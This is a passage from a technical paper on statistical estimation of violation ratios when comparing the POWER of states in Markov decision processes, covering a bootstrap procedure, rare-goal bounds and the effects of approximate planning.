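Their ratio also squares the differences before adding them, so large differences count for more. Squaring the differences for the veto and the boost under uniform utilities changes the ratio of A over B from 1/5 to 1/9. The link to reweighted priors holds only for the unsquared ratio. A squared ratio below 1/2 doesn't guarantee a higher average. For example, an option that trails by 1 in three of four equally likely cases and leads by 2 in the fourth has a squared ratio of 3/7 but a lower average.

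### A procedure for states

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, and Oberman do not report violation ratios for the states they compare. The following procedure, adapted from the methods for lotteries, would produce these ratios for any Markov decision process small enough to solve.

1. Choose a base prior over goals, a discount rate γ and a common scale for the goals, such as rewards between 0 and 1.
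2. Draw n goals from the prior.
3. For each goal, find the optimal value of every state by value iteration. Start with a value of 0 everywhere, and repeatedly replace each state's value by its reward plus γ times the highest expected value that any action gives at the next step. Then subtract the state's own reward and normalise as in POWER.
4. For each goal, subtract the attainable value of s′ from that of s to get g. Let N be the average loss and P the average gain, and compute N/(N + P). The ratio in the other direction is 1 minus this number.
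5. Draw n goals with replacement from the sample, keep each goal's two values together, and recompute the ratio. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
6. Report the ratio, its range and the factor K = (1 − ε)/ε, along with N and P.

Both states must be evaluated on the same sampled goals, because the ratio compares them goal by goal. One run of value iteration gives the values of all states, so a single sample of goals is enough to compare every pair.

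With rewards between 0 and 1, the normalised attainable values after k rounds of value iteration are too low by at most γ^(k − 1). For γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 0.01 after 460 rounds and below 0.0001 after 918.

This estimate is simpler than the one for lotteries. We know g exactly for each sampled goal, apart from the small error in value iteration, so goals for which the states tie add nothing to N or P. The ordinary bootstrap therefore works even with many ties. We can also sample as many goals as we like, whereas the data on Spanish workers are limited.

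For the veto and the boost under uniform utilities, no value iteration is necessary, because g is (0.3x − 0.1)R, where R is the range of the utilities and x is the position of the middle one. The estimate should approach the exact ratio of 0.2. We can derive how fast. In a large sample, the error is close to the sample average of

(loss − 0.2 × |g|) / (average of |g|)

where the loss is |g| for goals that favour B and 0 for the rest. The average of |g| is 1/24 and the average of R² is 0.3, which gives this quantity a standard deviation of about 0.43. The standard error of the estimated ratio is therefore about 0.43/√n.

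| Number of sampled goals | Range of 95% of estimates | Corresponding factor K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 7.6 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 4.8 to 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.192 to 0.208 | 4.2 to 3.8 |

From a hundred sampled goals, we can tell that A has the higher average, but not whether its lead holds at a factor of 3. The cautious choice is to quote the factor at the upper end of the range for ε. If the range includes 1/2, we can't tell from the sample which state has the higher average.

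### Rare goals with large objections

The bootstrap can only reuse goals that are in the sample. Suppose s is better than s′ by 0.01 for all goals except a rare kind, which has probability 0.002 and for which s is worse by 1. The true violation ratio is then about 0.17, and K is 5. A sample of 500 goals has a 0.37 probability of containing none of the rare kind. If it contains none, the estimate and every bootstrap estimate are 0, which suggests that s is certain to be better for every goal.

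We can guard against this with a bound. If none of n sampled goals favours s′, we can be 95% confident that such goals have a probability below about 3/n. No loss can exceed 1, so the same bound applies to N. With 500 goals, this only limits N to 0.006, which is not much less than the average gain of 0.01. To establish a ratio below 5%, we would need N to be at most 0.01/19, which would take about 5,700 sampled goals with no losses.

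Sampling suspicious goals deliberately is more efficient. For instance, we could draw a fifth of the sample from goals that reward a single state, then reduce their weight in N and P to match their probability in the prior. This helps only with kinds of goals we have thought of. A search for the goal with the largest loss, as in the calculation of worst-case shortfall, can find others.

### Near-ties and imperfect planning

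The violation ratio divides one difference by another, so it can be unstable when two options are almost the same. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* gives an example in which the Lorenz curves for Spanish incomes in 2008 and 2010 are so close that the estimated ratio is very small but its upper confidence limit is large. The paper therefore uses two numbers, the signed difference between the curves and the total area between them. No single index could replace these two and vary smoothly. If a series of lotteries approaches X and X dominates each of them, the violation ratio of X is 0 throughout the series but undefined when a lottery equals X.

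When we compare states, a small g causes problems only when errors in the attainable values are as large as the differences between them. For example, the kitchen and the library have the same attainable value for every goal, so the true ratio is 0/0. A planner that makes tiny errors could return any ratio from 0 to 1 for them, and we could tell only from the size of N and P that there was nothing to compare.

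Value iteration takes too long in large environments, so we have to estimate attainable values with an approximate planner. Random planner errors that average zero leave the average of g unchanged but can only raise the average of |g|. This pushes the ratio towards 1/2 and makes a ranking look less robust than it is. For the veto and the boost, errors that doubled the average of |g| would raise the ratio from 0.2 to 0.35 and lower K from 4 to 1.9.

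Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse the ranking. State A leads B by only 0.025 on average, so a planner that finds the best option in B but misses 4% of the attainable value in A would make the two states look equal. Bootstrapping over goals would not reveal the error because it reuses the same faulty values. One check is to give the planner more computing time and see whether the ratio changes.

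Whether a planner's failures count as errors depends on what we want to measure. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER uses the best policy the agent knows about. If the agent will use the same planner, we need the values the planner reaches, and a state whose best options the agent cannot find does give it less power in this sense.
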